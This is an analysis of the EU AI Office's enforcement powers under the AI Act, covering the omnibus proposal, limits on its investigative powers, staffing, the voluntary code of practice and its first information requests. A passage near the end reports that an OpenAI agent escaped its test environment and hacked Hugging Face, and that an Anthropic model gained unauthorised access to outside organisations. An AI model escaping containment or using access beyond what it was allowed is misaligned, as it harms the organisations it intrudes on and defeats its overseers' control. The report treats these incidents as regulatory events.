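The AI omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to the Act, would extend this role. As Christoph describes the proposal, the Office would have exclusive authority over AI systems built on a model from the same provider, and over those that are, or are part of, a very large online platform. A national regulator could then no longer open its own case against a chatbot in either group. The proposal would also delay the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but it would not change the Office's powers over models or the date those powers begin.

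Under the omnibus proposal, the Office would be the only supervisor of some of the most widely used AI products in Europe, even in cases that concern a single country. This is a larger role than in the Spanish proposal that Moës summarised, which left most local cases to national authorities. Having one supervisor would make decisions more consistent, but the same staff would have more work and there would be nobody to step in if the Office did nothing.

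Governments disagreed about how much discretion the Office should have over opening cases. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports that an early compromise text in the Council would have obliged the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The next version merely allowed it to start an investigation. An obligation would have protected officials from pressure to drop a case against an important company, but it could also have forced a small team to pursue weak cases while more dangerous ones waited. Both texts were drafts from the negotiations that led to the political agreement of May 2026, not the final law.

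### How strong are the powers?

Christoph calls the Office's powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The main support for this is that the Commission can examine a model's source code and take the model off the market in 27 countries without waiting for national regulators, whose uneven work has slowed enforcement of the data protection law.

CMS was less positive in 2024. It acknowledged that the Act lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to enforce the rules on models, which is broader than the list of measures available to national authorities. But it pointed out that the Office lacks specific investigative powers like those the Commission has under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act, for example, lets the Commission inspect a company's premises. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no such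 power over model providers, although Parliament had wanted unannounced inspections in its June 2023 version of the law.

Both assessments can be right, because they concern different problems. Testers need access to the model to find out whether it helps with cyberattacks, and a search of the company's offices would add little. Investigators need internal messages and records to find out whether managers knew about the flaw and released the model anyway. The Office can request these, but it cannot independently check that the company has handed over everything, so it has to rely on the threat of a fine, whistleblowers, or contradictions between documents.

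The Office also needs enough staff to use its powers. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030. If the Office can evaluate only a few models a year, in practice it will still judge most providers on documents they wrote themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2025

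The duties on providers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models released before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. During the first year the Office could only talk to companies informally, and it relied heavily on a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Christoph, while Meta was the most prominent company that did not.

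Signing the code affects how the Office treats a company, though it does not prove that the company obeys the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive "increased trust", and enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. This lets a small office concentrate on the companies that have promised the least. The arrangement is weaker than the one Moës wanted, because he thought outsiders should examine the most capable models, and those belong largely to companies that have signed.

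In May 2026, Christoph said the Office could either send requests to all signatories at the start, establishing a routine check, or wait until something went wrong. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

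The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Others dealt with copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the Office's voluntary dialogues or had not published a summary of their training content. If this account is accurate, the Office has used its powers both for routine checks and to press companies that had not cooperated.

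Over the summer, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models.

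In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the two incidents after the Office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round. In either case, the Office wanted more than the companies' own accounts, as Moës had hoped it would. As far as press reports up to early December 2026 show, it had not yet evaluated a model, ordered any measures or proposed a fine.

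The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. One difficulty is that the Act applies only to providers that place a model on the EU market, and an agent in a company's test environment may run on an unreleased model. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

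Some arguments support the Commission. A provider must notify it of a very large model as soon as the provider knows training will cross the threshold, which suggests that at least some duties begin before release. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, although a company might do that only as a precaution. If the narrower reading prevails, the Office will be able to withdraw a dangerous model from the market but will have little power over it during development, when Moës's outside experts could have done the most to prevent harm.
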